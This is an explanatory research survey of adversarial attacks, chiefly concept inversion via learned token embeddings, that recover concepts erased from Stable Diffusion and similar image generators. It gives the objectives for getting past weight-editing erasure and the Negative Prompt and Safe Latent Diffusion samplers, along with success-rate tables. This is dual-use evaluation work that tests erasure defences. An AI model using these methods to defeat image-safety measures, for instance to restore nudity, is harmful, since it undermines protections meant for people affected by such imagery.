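# Adversarial prompts that recover concepts erased from image generators

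## What is concept erasure, and how is its failure measured?

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Concept erasure means changing such a model after training, or changing how people sample pictures from it, so that it stops producing one chosen thing, such as nudity, a painter's style, a celebrity's face, or an object like a church. Since 2023 researchers have attacked erased models with unusual inputs, and they often get the erased thing back. The significance of such a result depends on what the erasure changed, what the attacker could access, and, more than one might expect, how the researchers scored the images.

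Demand for concept erasure comes from open models. Stable Diffusion, the model in most of these studies, learned from billions of images scraped from the web, and anyone can download its weights (the numbers set by training). Its first version came with a filter against unsafe output, but users who have the code can switch it off. Retraining on cleaner data takes a lot of computing and only partly works. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on data filtered to remove explicit images, took 150,000 GPU-hours to train. On a standard set of test prompts, it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Gandikota and colleagues instead edited the finished weights, which requires only the concept's name and a short run of extra training. They claimed that the result "cannot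 be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent model. Given the prompt "a church on a hill", for example, it works on a compressed representation of the image, called the latent, and turns this into pixels only at the end.

1. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, its token embedding. The text encoder then turns these into a sequence of vectors that reflect the whole phrase. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the text encoder is half of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Call its output $c$.
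2. The sampler draws a random latent $z_T$ from a Gaussian distribution. This is the initial noise. A number, the seed, fixes it, so the same prompt and seed give the same picture again.
3. The denoiser, a network of the U-Net type, predicts the noise in the current latent with $c$ as its guide. The sampler takes some of that noise away, which gives $z_{T-1}$, and repeats the step (around fifty times is common) until it reaches $z_0$.
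4. A decoder turns $z_0$ into the finished image.

The text enters the denoiser through its cross-attention layers, where much of the erasure is done. Each layer multiplies every text vector $c_i$ by two weight matrices to get a key, $k_i = W_k c_i$, and a value, $v_i = W_v c_i$. Each region of the partly denoised image has a query $q$, and the attention map, proportional to $\mathrm{softmax}(qk^T)$, determines how much of each word's value is added to that region. Changing the key and value for "church" removes the word's effect on the picture, though the rest of the denoiser may still encode as much about what churches look like as before.

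Training minimises the denoising loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{z,c,t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $z$ is the latent of a training image and $c$ is the encoded caption. Training mixes Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ into $z$ to make the noisy latent $z_t$, and the randomly chosen step $t$ sets the noise level. The denoiser, with weights $\theta$, predicts that noise as $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$. The squared norm is the prediction's squared error, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over images, captions, steps and noise. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise this average, while several recovery attacks freeze $\theta$ and minimise the same quantity by varying the prompt. For example, they take a picture of a church and search for the input that lets the erased model best predict the noise added to it.

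At generation time the sampler exaggerates the prompt's influence, a technique known as classifier-free guidance:

$$\tilde\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right]$$

The term $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$ is the prediction without a prompt, which the same network can make because training sometimes drops the caption. The bracket is what the prompt adds to that prediction. The guidance scale $\alpha$, which is greater than 1 and typically 7.5, multiplies the bracket, and the sampler uses the resulting noise estimate, $\tilde\epsilon_\theta$. Much of concept erasure reuses the bracket with a minus sign.

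### The methods under attack

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, trains the denoiser to run guidance backwards. A frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, supplies the target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the concept's name, $\eta$ is the strength of the push away from it, and training minimises the squared difference between the two sides. After training, the words "Van Gogh" steer the picture away from Van Gogh's style. The ESD-x variant tunes only the cross-attention layers, which suits removing styles because the effect stays mostly tied to the painter's name. ESD-u tunes the other layers, which suits removing nudity because it can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10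 increased the share of nudity cases removed from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on unrelated objects from 7% to 34%.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does without training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, solve directly for new key and value matrices $W$:

$$\min_W \sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W^{\mathrm{old}}c_*\rVert_2^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\mathrm{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2$$

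$E$ contains the concepts to erase, $P$ contains those to preserve, and $W^{\mathrm{old}}$ is the original matrix. The replacement $c_*$ is "art" for a painter's name and the empty prompt for nudity. This least-squares problem has an exact solution. The edit takes under a minute and could erase about 100 artists at once before image quality degraded.

*Forget-Me-Not* (FMN; Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes the denoiser to shrink the attention maps for the concept's tokens, in as few as 35 steps or about 30 seconds. The team had considered deleting those tokens from the vocabulary, but rejected the idea because someone could learn a new vector to replace a deleted token. Other researchers later ran roughly this attack on FMN itself.

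Ablating Concepts (AC, also written CA) overwrites the target concept with a broader "anchor" concept. The main variant in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) trains the denoiser so that its prediction for a painting of olive trees in the style of Van Gogh matches its prediction for a plain painting of olive trees. A second variant resumes normal training on Van Gogh prompts paired with pictures of ordinary paintings. Both variants take around five minutes.

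*Selective Amnesia* (SA; Heng and Soh, 2023) borrows from continual learning, the study of how networks learn new tasks without losing old ones. It trains the model to produce user-chosen surrogate images when prompted for the erased concept. A penalty keeps the most important weights near their old values, and training also includes generated images of everything else. Heng and Soh added surrogates because a small model trained only to make handwritten zeros less likely still drew zeros and got worse at the other digits.

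The remaining two methods act at sampling time. Negative Prompt (NP), a trick from the Stable Diffusion user community, replaces the no-prompt prediction in the guidance formula with the prediction for the unwanted concept, so that every step moves away from that concept. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (SLD; Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) keeps the no-prompt prediction and subtracts a further safety term inside the bracket. That term acts only on parts of the latent where the prompt pulls towards the unwanted concept, and it can stay off for the first few steps while the composition forms. SLD has four strengths, from Weak to Max, and Max often behaves much like a negative prompt.

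ESD, UCE, FMN, AC and SA change the model's weights, while NP and SLD leave them unchanged and add an extra term during sampling. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can remove that term and undo the erasure, so NP and SLD protect only where somebody else controls the sampler.

The five weight-changing methods all identify the concept by its name or by prompts that contain it. No term in their objectives directly addresses inputs that produce the concept some other way. Definitions in the literature have the same gap. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe erasure as preventing the concept "across all inputs", but their formal definition covers only prompts that include the concept. A model could satisfy that definition and still draw a church when given some odd string of tokens. Pham, Marshall and colleagues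 (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, suspected that all seven methods had this flaw, which they called input filtering.

All seven date from 2022 or 2023, and several remain standard baselines. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) compares its method with ESD, AC and UCE. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) keeps UCE because it fits any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a newer sampling scheme called flow matching, but *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which studies flow-matching models, still lists ESD among its baselines. The early attack results come mostly from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and may not carry over to current generators.

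### What the attacker may use

A recovery attack is a search for an input that makes the erased model produce the concept. Studies differ widely in what they assume the attacker has. Pham and colleagues study the white-box setting and assume a strong attacker, who has the erased model's weights, understands the erasure method, can fetch example images from a search engine and has a fair amount of computing power.

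Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, also give the attacker the erased model's weights, plus a target image that shows the concept. Their attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, adds three to five tokens before an ordinary prompt. They compare it with another attack, P4D, which also needs the original model because it is designed to make the erased denoiser's predictions match the original's. Access to both models is a stronger assumption, though it is easy to meet for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is public. Using both also takes longer, about 35 minutes per prompt on one graphics card compared with 26 for UnlearnDiffAtk.

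An attacker may have much less access to the model. ESD, UCE and FMN don't change the text encoder, so someone can search for promising prompts using a public copy of CLIP, without access to the erased denoiser. A black-box attacker has the least access and can only type prompts and look at the results, like a customer of a web service. This attacker can use a hard prompt, because it consists of real vocabulary tokens that anyone can type, but not a learned vector, which has to be inserted into the model as numbers.

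The erased model's weights stay fixed in all of these tests, and with NP and SLD the sampler must stay fixed as well. Pham and colleagues explain that retraining the model on enough pictures of churches would trivially bring churches back. This would happen even if the erasure had destroyed every trace of them, so it would not show whether the erasure had worked. Real attackers don't have to follow this rule.

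### Scoring the images

The usual test set for nudity and other unsafe content is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts). Schramowski and colleagues searched Lexica, a public archive of Stable Diffusion prompts, for 26 keywords and collected the prompts behind the top 250 images for each. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Few of the prompts describe such content explicitly, and an automatic text scorer rated only 1.5% as toxic, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated an inappropriate image 39% of the time.

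That 39% combines the results of two detectors, NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, and Q16, which flags a wider range of offensive content. Both also flag some inoffensive images, and the 9% rate under the strongest SLD setting is roughly the detectors' own false-positive rate. Counts are also hard to compare across papers. In the ESD study, NudeNet found 796 images with exposed body parts from the original model on I2P, while Pham and colleagues report 382 with the same prompts and model version. Different thresholds or lists of body parts would explain the gap.

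Other concepts need other tests. For Van Gogh's style, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier on the WikiArt collection to sort pictures into 129 styles. A "top-1" success means that Van Gogh is the classifier's first guess, and "top-3" means that he is among its first three. People can also rate style, but they are hesitant even about genuine works. In the ESD study, raters used a five-point scale to show how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as five reference works, and they gave genuine works only 3.85 on average. For objects, nearly all studies use ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ten easily distinguished classes such as church, parachute and golf ball. For faces, Pham and colleagues used a celebrity detector from GIPHY, which recognised two film actors in 91% of the original model's images.

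Studies usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts for which the detector finds the erased concept in the output. The no-attack rate is the same share with the prompts unaltered. Zhang and colleagues tested 50 prompts asking for Van Gogh's style on an ESD model with that style erased. One prompt produced a Van Gogh by the top-1 standard, for a no-attack rate of 2%. With UnlearnDiffAtk's extra tokens in front, 16 did, for an ASR of 32%. This ASR includes the prompt that worked without the attack, so the attack itself accounts for 15 of the 16 successes. With only 50 prompts, each one changes the rate by two percentage points, and a standard 95% interval for the ASR runs from about 21% to 46%. Under the looser top-3 standard, the same experiment gives a no-attack rate of 16% and an ASR of 76%.

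An ASR reported without its no-attack rate can therefore mislead badly. UCE with Van Gogh erased reached 94% under the same attack, but 62% of the prompts had already worked unmodified. The original model's score matters as well. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a recognisable cassette player in only 6.4% of Pham and colleagues' images, so an erased model's 0.2% is weak evidence that the erasure worked.

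The no-attack rate can vary widely between studies, even for the same concept and erasure method. Three teams used ESD to erase churches from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ResNet-50 to classify the resulting images. Gandikota and colleagues still found a church in 54.2% of images and Pham and colleagues in 0.8%, each using 500 images generated from a one-line prompt. Zhang and colleagues used 50 varied prompts written by GPT-4 and found one in 14%. The prompts differed between studies, and the erased models probably did too. UnlearnDiffAtk then reached 60% on churches, which is a serious breach if the no-attack rate is 14% but would be barely worth reporting if it were 54%.

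## Can a learned input vector bring an erased concept back?

A learned input vector can usually bring an erased concept back in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Pham and colleagues ran the first broad test in a 2023 study, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They attacked the seven erasure methods described earlier, which were all the ones they knew of for Stable Diffusion by September 2023. To test their suspicion that the methods filter inputs, they searched for vectors that correspond to no word but still produce the erased concept. They named the attack concept inversion, though later papers often call it CCE, after the study's title.

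### Learning a word from pictures

Concept inversion builds on textual inversion, a technique that Gal and colleagues developed for personalising image generators. A user with a few photos of their own cat could give the model a new word for that cat without retraining anything. Turned against a model with churches erased, it works like this:

1. Collect example images. Pham and colleagues used 30 for an object and six for an artist's style, on the assumption that an attacker can find them with an image search.
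2. Add a placeholder word to the vocabulary and give it a token embedding, $v$.
3. Freeze the text encoder, the denoiser and everything else, so that $v$ is the only thing that can change.
4. Take one of the church pictures, compress it to a latent, mix in noise, and run the denoiser with a prompt that contains the placeholder. Measure the error in its noise prediction and adjust $v$ slightly to reduce that error. Pham and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 steps with four pictures at a time, on a single graphics card.
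5. Put the placeholder into new prompts, such as "A photo of a" followed by the new word.

Step 4 searches for an approximate solution to

$$v_*=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_{z,c_*,t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_*,t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $c_*$ is the encoded prompt with the placeholder in it, and so depends on $v$. This is the ordinary denoising loss with the weights $\theta$ held fixed. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 a token embedding has 768 numbers, so the search adjusts 768 numbers and leaves the hundreds of millions of weights alone. It still requires access to those weights, because working out which way to move $v$ means tracing the error back through the denoiser and the text encoder.

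A learned vector $v$ gives an attacker many more possible inputs than real words do. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, each a single point in the embedding space, while $v$ can be any point in that space. *SuMa* (2025), which proposes its own erasure method, gives this as the reason concept inversion is harder to defend against than UnlearnDiffAtk, which only combines existing tokens.

Pham and colleagues also point out that erasure lowers $P_\theta(x\mid y)$, the probability of an image $x$ of a church given a prompt $y$, only for certain prompts. A robust method would lower $P_\theta(x)$, the probability of the image over all possible inputs, but nobody can calculate that in practice. They suggest adversarial training instead, which means finding inputs that still produce the erased concept and training the model against those too. Several later methods do this.

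### Getting past Negative Prompt

Plain textual inversion worked against the five methods that change weights, though not on every object. It failed against NP, which seems odd at first because NP leaves the original model intact.

Pham and colleagues report the failure without explaining it, but the guidance formula suggests a reason. Write $\epsilon_\varnothing$ for the denoiser's prediction with no prompt, $\epsilon_c$ for its prediction given "church", and $\epsilon_*$ for its prediction given the placeholder. Because NP puts the unwanted concept where the no-prompt prediction used to be, the sampler uses

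$$\tilde\epsilon_{\mathrm{NP}}=\epsilon_c+\alpha\left(\epsilon_*-\epsilon_c\right)$$

Plain textual inversion does not account for this formula. It trains the placeholder on the bare denoiser, where a good result is a vector that works about as well as the word "church", so $\epsilon_*\approx\epsilon_c$. The bracket then nearly vanishes, leaving only $\epsilon_c$, which is a prediction for a church at an effective guidance scale of 1. Stable Diffusion normally uses about 7.5.

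Pham and colleagues therefore put the altered guidance into the objective:

$$v_*=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert\left(\epsilon_\varnothing+\alpha(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing)\right)-\left(\epsilon_c+\alpha(\epsilon_*-\epsilon_c)\right)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The first part is the noise estimate that an unprotected sampler would use for "church". The second is what NP's sampler uses when the prompt contains the placeholder. Making the two equal gives

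$$\epsilon_*-\epsilon_\varnothing=\left(2-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right)\left(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing\right)$$

With $\alpha=7.5$, the placeholder has to pull the prediction towards a church about 1.87 times as far as the word "church" does. No single vector will do this exactly for every latent and noise level, but the search is now for one that overshoots the concept enough to cancel the defence.

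The actual noise $\epsilon$ no longer appears in this objective. The target comes from the model's own response to the word "church", which NP leaves available. Success against NP shows that an attacker can get around the altered sampler without switching it off. It does not test whether the weights still encode churches, because NP is not meant to remove them from the weights.

### Approximating Safe Latent Diffusion

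Plain textual inversion had a similar problem with SLD, which subtracts a safety term $\gamma_t$ inside the guidance bracket. The loss again compares the unprotected estimate for "church" with the protected estimate for the placeholder:

$$\left\lVert\left(\epsilon_\varnothing+\alpha(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing)\right)-\left(\epsilon_\varnothing+\mu(\epsilon_*-\epsilon_\varnothing-\gamma_t)\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

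Here $\mu$ is SLD's guidance scale. If $\mu=\alpha$, the two estimates match when $\epsilon_*=\epsilon_c+\gamma_t$, so the placeholder has to supply the church plus what the safety term subtracts.

The safety term $\gamma_t$ is hard to compute because SLD gives it momentum, so each step's term includes a running average of the earlier ones. Calculating it exactly for a late step would require working through every earlier step and keeping the intermediate results in memory. Pham and colleagues instead start the running average at zero and calculate the term only at evenly spaced steps (35 in the experiments), adjusting $v$ along the way. They also had to cut the batch size from four images to one.

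This was enough to recover concepts from SLD's Weak and Medium settings, and mostly from Strong. SLD-Max resisted the attack best. Its safety term is larger, acts on more of the latent, and starts at the first step, so the placeholder has more to cancel and any error in the approximation probably matters more. Pham and colleagues found that more GPU memory gave a better approximation and a stronger attack, so some of SLD-Max's resistance may come from their limited GPU memory.

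SLD decides where to act by comparing the prediction for the prompt with the prediction for the unwanted concept, and a high threshold makes it act on parts of the picture that have little to do with that concept. Pham and colleagues warn that SLD-Max can entirely change what an image depicts. They support this with sample images but don't measure how often it happens.

### How much came back

For objects, Pham and colleagues erased each of ten classes in turn and generated 500 images per class, first with the object's name and then with the learned placeholder. The figures below are the percentage of images in which ResNet-50's top prediction was the erased object.

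| Model | Ten objects, by name | Ten objects, after attack | Church, by name | Church, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.9 | – | 79.6 | – |
| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 | 0.8 | 87.4 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 59.4 | 10.0 | 82.2 |
| FMN | 3.9 | 44.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AC | 0.04 | 45.5 | 0.4 | 72.6 |
| SA | 10.6 | 40.3 | 56.2 | 65.6 |
| NP | 28.6 | 76.2 | 25.4 | 78.4 |
| SLD-Medium | 23.0 | 79.5 | 20.6 | 72.0 |

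The ICLR version reports an average rise from 13.68% to 68.8% "across all methods", but that average covers only the four methods in its main text (ESD, UCE, NP and SLD-Medium). An earlier version by Pham and colleagues reports a rise from 9.89% to 57.94% across all seven. NP and SLD raise both averages. For the five methods that change the weights, the averages work out at 3.5% before the attack and 50.0% after it, which is still a very large recovery given that the original model scores only 77.9%.

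Pham and colleagues conclude that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented", which is stronger than their table supports. FMN's church model produced no recognisable churches before or after the attack, its English springer model did no better, and its chain saw model went from 0.0% to 0.2%. SA's chain saw model reached only 2.0%. The team argues that erasure had damaged the resistant models generally, since they were often bad at drawing unrelated things too.

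This is plausible, particularly for FMN, whose developers had released training scripts only for faces. Pham and colleagues had to choose the settings for objects themselves. They adjusted them until the erasure looked effective, and could easily have gone too far. They illustrate the damage with sample images but give no quality score for each failed attack, so a reader can't tell how much damage accompanied the resistance, or whether a gentler version of FMN would have resisted as well.

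The increase to 65.6% for SA on churches is hardly a recovery, because the model still drew a church in 56.2% of images when asked for one by name.

After the attack, ESD's church result is 87.4%, higher than the original model's 79.6%. This may be because the team fitted the placeholder to pictures chosen as examples of the object, so it leads to more typical churches than the word does. The after-attack figure is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge survived, but it is good evidence that the erased model can produce churches without any change to its weights.

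Pham and colleagues also checked that the placeholders worked as words and didn't just reproduce the example pictures. They used CLIP to score how closely generated images resembled the examples and how well ordinary text could place the learned concept in new scenes. The erased models scored about as well as the original on both. The attack also brought back styles and faces, as well as nudity from most models. The team ran control experiments to test whether textual inversion could be teaching a model something new.

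### Using the vector in practice

An attacker can't type a learned vector into a prompt box, so they have to add it to the text encoder's table of token embeddings and link it to a placeholder word. Anyone running Stable Diffusion on their own computer can do this with standard tools, but on a web service it works only if the service accepts custom embeddings.

Someone with the erased model's weights could retrain the model or download the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead of using the attack. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their attack has limited practicality and recommend it as a test of erasure methods. It suits that purpose well, because if a method has removed a concept from the weights, changing a single input vector should not bring the concept back.

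Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *M-ErasureBench* that people routinely use learned vectors, or embeddings, to personalise image generators. Once somebody has made one, others can use it without example images or any training.

Weng and colleagues also tested an attacker who can insert a vector but can't read the erased model's weights. This attacker learns the vector on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then uses it on the erased model. They erased ten everyday classes, such as airplane and dog, with ESD, UCE and Receler, a newer method that includes adversarial training. The original model generated the reference pictures, and they learned a separate vector from each one. They then used an object detector to measure how often the outputs contained the erased object. With ordinary prompts, the detector found the requested object in 96.1% of the original model's outputs.

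| Input to the erased model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt naming the object | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Vector learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| The same, with noise added to the reference pictures | 74.0 | 54.2 | little change |
| Vector learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |

Access to the erased weights makes a very large difference. A vector learned on the original model probably has nearly the same effect as the object's name, which is where erasure is strongest. A vector learned on the erased model can succeed only through something the erasure missed.

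The result with noise fits this reading. Weng and colleagues added slight random noise to the reference pictures before learning the vectors, to make the vectors drift in meaning. The ESD figure rose from 41.2% to 74.0%, even though the attacker still hadn't seen the erased model. The Receler figure barely changed. Receler's adversarial training seems to cover a wider area around the name, but a vector learned directly on the Receler model still worked more than half the time.

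### Later attacks and defences

Concept inversion is still a useful test, since methods built to resist other attacks often fail it. *SuMa* reports that two such methods, RACE and AdvUnlearn, remain vulnerable to it. RACE searches for adversarial tokens with a faster version of UnlearnDiffAtk and then erases those tokens as well. AdvUnlearn does much the same but adds a penalty to protect image quality. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports state-of-the-art robustness across nine concepts for its method, S-GRACE, but lists concept inversion among the method's unsolved weaknesses.

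A low success rate for prompt attacks is weak evidence that an erasure method resists learned vectors. *AEGIS* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports that UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds on only 6% of church prompts against its method, compared with 60% against ESD. Its main comparisons use UnlearnDiffAtk, P4D and Ring-A-Bell, which all search for prompts. The method may well resist learned vectors too, but those comparisons don't test this.

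The obvious defence is to run concept inversion during erasure. STEREO repeatedly learns vectors that recover the concept from the erased model, then returns to the original model and erases all of those vectors together. *SuMa* describes STEREO as withstanding every attack that existed at the time.

*The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (2025) introduces SubAttack, which learns a set of token embeddings at right angles to one another, each able to bring the erased concept back. Together they span a low-dimensional subspace, the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding them. An erasure method that blocks one of these vectors can leave the others working. The paper reports that SubAttack succeeds more often than earlier attacks and that its vectors also work across different prompts, initial noise and models.

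Its defence, SubDefense, uses the same subspace. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are the learned directions, scaled to length 1, a projection replaces each token embedding $v$ with

$$v'=v-UU^{\top}v$$

which removes the part of $v$ that lies in the subspace and keeps the rest. It can be added to models that already have another defence, including STEREO. The paper is careful to say that the recovered subspace need not be unique, and that the concept's full representation may not be linear. A projection can remove the directions that SubAttack found, but it offers no guarantee about directions that a different search might find.

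Researchers were still using concept inversion on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2026, though not always with the same settings. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) tests its method, PARSE, against four attacks, including concept inversion. The paper trains textual inversion for 1,000 steps, as Pham and colleagues did, but with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$ instead of $5\times10^{-3}$. Weng and colleagues used $5\times10^{-4}$ for 1,500 steps. The learning rate controls how far the vector moves at each step, and the 2026 paper's rate is nominally 2,500 times smaller than Pham and colleagues' rate. Software can rescale learning rates, so comparing them directly is risky. Still, a vector that hardly moves from its starting point is a weak attack, and a low success rate under one paper's settings may not hold under another's.

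*Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) found that attacks designed for Stable Diffusion recovered very little on Flux, a newer generator that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. The paper attributes this to differences in how text information reaches the image. It then describes an attack designed around Flux's attention maps that did recover erased concepts, so the failure of the older attacks had not shown that the concepts were gone.

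## Do learned vectors recover old knowledge or teach the concept anew?

Learned vectors probably recover old knowledge in most cases, but nobody appears to have run the experiment that would settle the question. The attack builds on textual inversion, which was designed to teach a generator a new concept from a few photos. An attacker who wants churches from an erased model also supplies photos of churches, so any churches the model then generates might come from those photos, in which case the erasure might have worked perfectly.

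Pham and colleagues point out that if textual inversion could produce wholly new concepts, even filtering the training data might not stop a model from generating them. Getting an erased model to generate a concept would then provide very little evidence about how well the erasure worked.

The argument for recovery needs three claims:

1. The attack changes only the input, so whatever the vector does not supply must come from the erased model's weights.
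2. The vector supplies too little to produce the concept in a model that never learned it.
3. The erased model produces the concept anyway, and does so often.

If all three claims hold, the weights still contain knowledge of the concept. Freezing the weights guarantees the claim about the input, and the high recovery rates for most objects and styles support the claim about the output. The remaining dispute is over whether a learned vector can teach the model the concept anew.

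### Concepts the model had hardly seen

In one of two controls, Pham and colleagues tried textual inversion on four film characters with Stable Diffusion 1.4. To see which characters were likely in the model's training data, they searched LAION-5B, a huge public collection of captioned web images, for the pictures that CLIP rated closest to each character. Sonic and Miles Morales turned up many times, Gwen Stacy rarely, and Spiderman 2099 not at all. Textual inversion did much worse on Gwen Stacy and Spiderman 2099.

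This is only weak evidence against teaching. The comparison consists of sample images, with no success rates. The characters also differ in more than frequency. Sonic has a simple cartoon shape, which alone might make him easier to learn. However, Spiderman 2099 is a variation on Spider-Man, whom Stable Diffusion had almost certainly seen, so the vector started with a large advantage and still did badly.

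The other control used MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. Pham and colleagues trained one diffusion model on all ten digits and another on every digit except zero, then tried to learn a vector that would make each model produce zeros. This worked less well on the model trained without zeros. The comparison is a good one because the models differ only in their training data. But the result doesn't show that inversion failed on the second model, and the team again gives pictures without a measurement. A model trained on nine digits also has few parts from which to build a tenth, while Stable Diffusion has learned a huge range of shapes and textures, so a vector might be able to teach it much more.

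Neither control includes an erased model. The controls suggest that teaching a concept anew with a learned vector is hard, but they don't show how much of the recovery from ESD or UCE could come from such teaching.

### How much can one vector carry?

The learned vector has 768 numbers, far fewer than the 16,384 in the latent of one 512-pixel image, so it can't hold a copy of even one of the 30 example photos.

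Teaching doesn't require copying, though, because a vector could instead describe the concept. Each of CLIP's roughly 49,000 tokens conveys a little under 16 bits of information, so a full prompt of 75 tokens conveys about 1,200. At 32 bits per number, the vector has room for more than 24,000. The search surely uses only a fraction of that capacity, but any description that fits in a prompt could in principle fit in the vector too. A model with churches erased can presumably still draw towers, stone walls and stained glass. A vector that combined these might produce images that a classifier labels as churches, even in a model that had never seen one.

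The results for individual objects give some reason to doubt that this is the main explanation. A golf ball, a white sphere with dimples, ought to be much easier to assemble from parts than a French horn, with its coils of brass tubing. The original model draws both almost every time. Yet after the attack on ESD, Pham and colleagues got recognisable French horns in 81.6% of images and golf balls in only 28.6%. With UCE, the figures were 99.4% and 18.6%. French horns were also recovered more often than golf balls with AC and SA, but less often with FMN. How easily an object can be described by words or parts seems to matter less than what each erasure left in the model.

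*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader comparison, testing seven erasure methods with textual inversion on ten objects and three art styles. The methods include gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at denoising pictures of the concept, and the task-vector method, which fine-tunes a copy of the model towards the concept and then moves the original weights the opposite way. RECE repeatedly finds embeddings that bring the concept back and edits them out. The figures are percentages of images that a classifier assigned to the requested concept.

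| Erasure method | Erased concept, by name | After textual inversion | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

If the learned vectors got the concept mainly from the example images, the attack should work about equally well on every model. Instead, its success rate ranges from 0.6% to 71.2%. However, the three most resistant models are also the worst at drawing unrelated things, and a damaged model may be worse at learning a concept from images as well as having lost the old one. Damage is a harder explanation to apply to the gap between the two ESD variants, because they draw unrelated concepts almost equally well. The attack works twice as often on ESD-x, which changes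 only the cross-attention layers. This fits the idea that ESD-x leaves more of the concept intact elsewhere in the denoiser.

### Reusing the vector on the original model

Pham and colleagues also put vectors learned on models with Van Gogh's style erased into the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, which then generated images in his style. They read this as further evidence that erasure only suppresses a concept for its usual embeddings. An earlier version of the study describes erasure as "merely remapping the concept in token space".

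The vector could work in both the original and erased models whether it recovers Van Gogh's style or teaches it anew. If it recovers the style, both models contain it, erasure broke the link from his name, and the vector uses another route that exists in both. But a vector that described swirling brushstrokes and strong yellows would also work in any model able to draw them, and an erased model is only an edited copy of the original. Reuse is even weaker evidence of recovery for SLD, one of the four methods tested, because SLD doesn't edit the weights at all.

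The result makes it unlikely that the vector exploits some quirk of the erased weights. A more informative test would put the vector into a model with the same text encoder but a denoiser never trained on Van Gogh's work. If his style appeared there, it would be coming from the vector.

### Attacks that take less from the examples

A prompt made of real tokens can carry much less information from the example images than a learned vector. Five tokens carry under 80 bits, and 64 tokens about 1,000. The prompt is also limited to meanings the text encoder already has, because its embeddings can't fall between those of real tokens.

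Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tried both kinds of attack on the same erased models. Their learned version adjusts the text encoder's entire output, which in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is 77 vectors of 768 numbers. That is over three times as many numbers as an image latent, so this attack is far more open than Pham and colleagues' single vector to the objection that it teaches the concept anew. Their other attack, RECORD, searches for 64 real tokens. The table gives the percentage of images that Stable Diffusion 2.1, used as a classifier, assigned to the erased concept.

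| Concept and erasure method | No attack | Learned encoder output | 64 real tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, ESD | 3.4 | 99.8 | 64.0 |
| Van Gogh, UCE | 52.8 | 91.4 | 97.6 |
| Van Gogh, AdvUnlearn | 0.8 | 92.8 | 33.0 |
| Church, ESD | 20.2 | 95.6 | 75.2 |
| Church, Scissorhands | 1.0 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
| Parachute, ESD | 0.8 | 91.2 | 44.6 |
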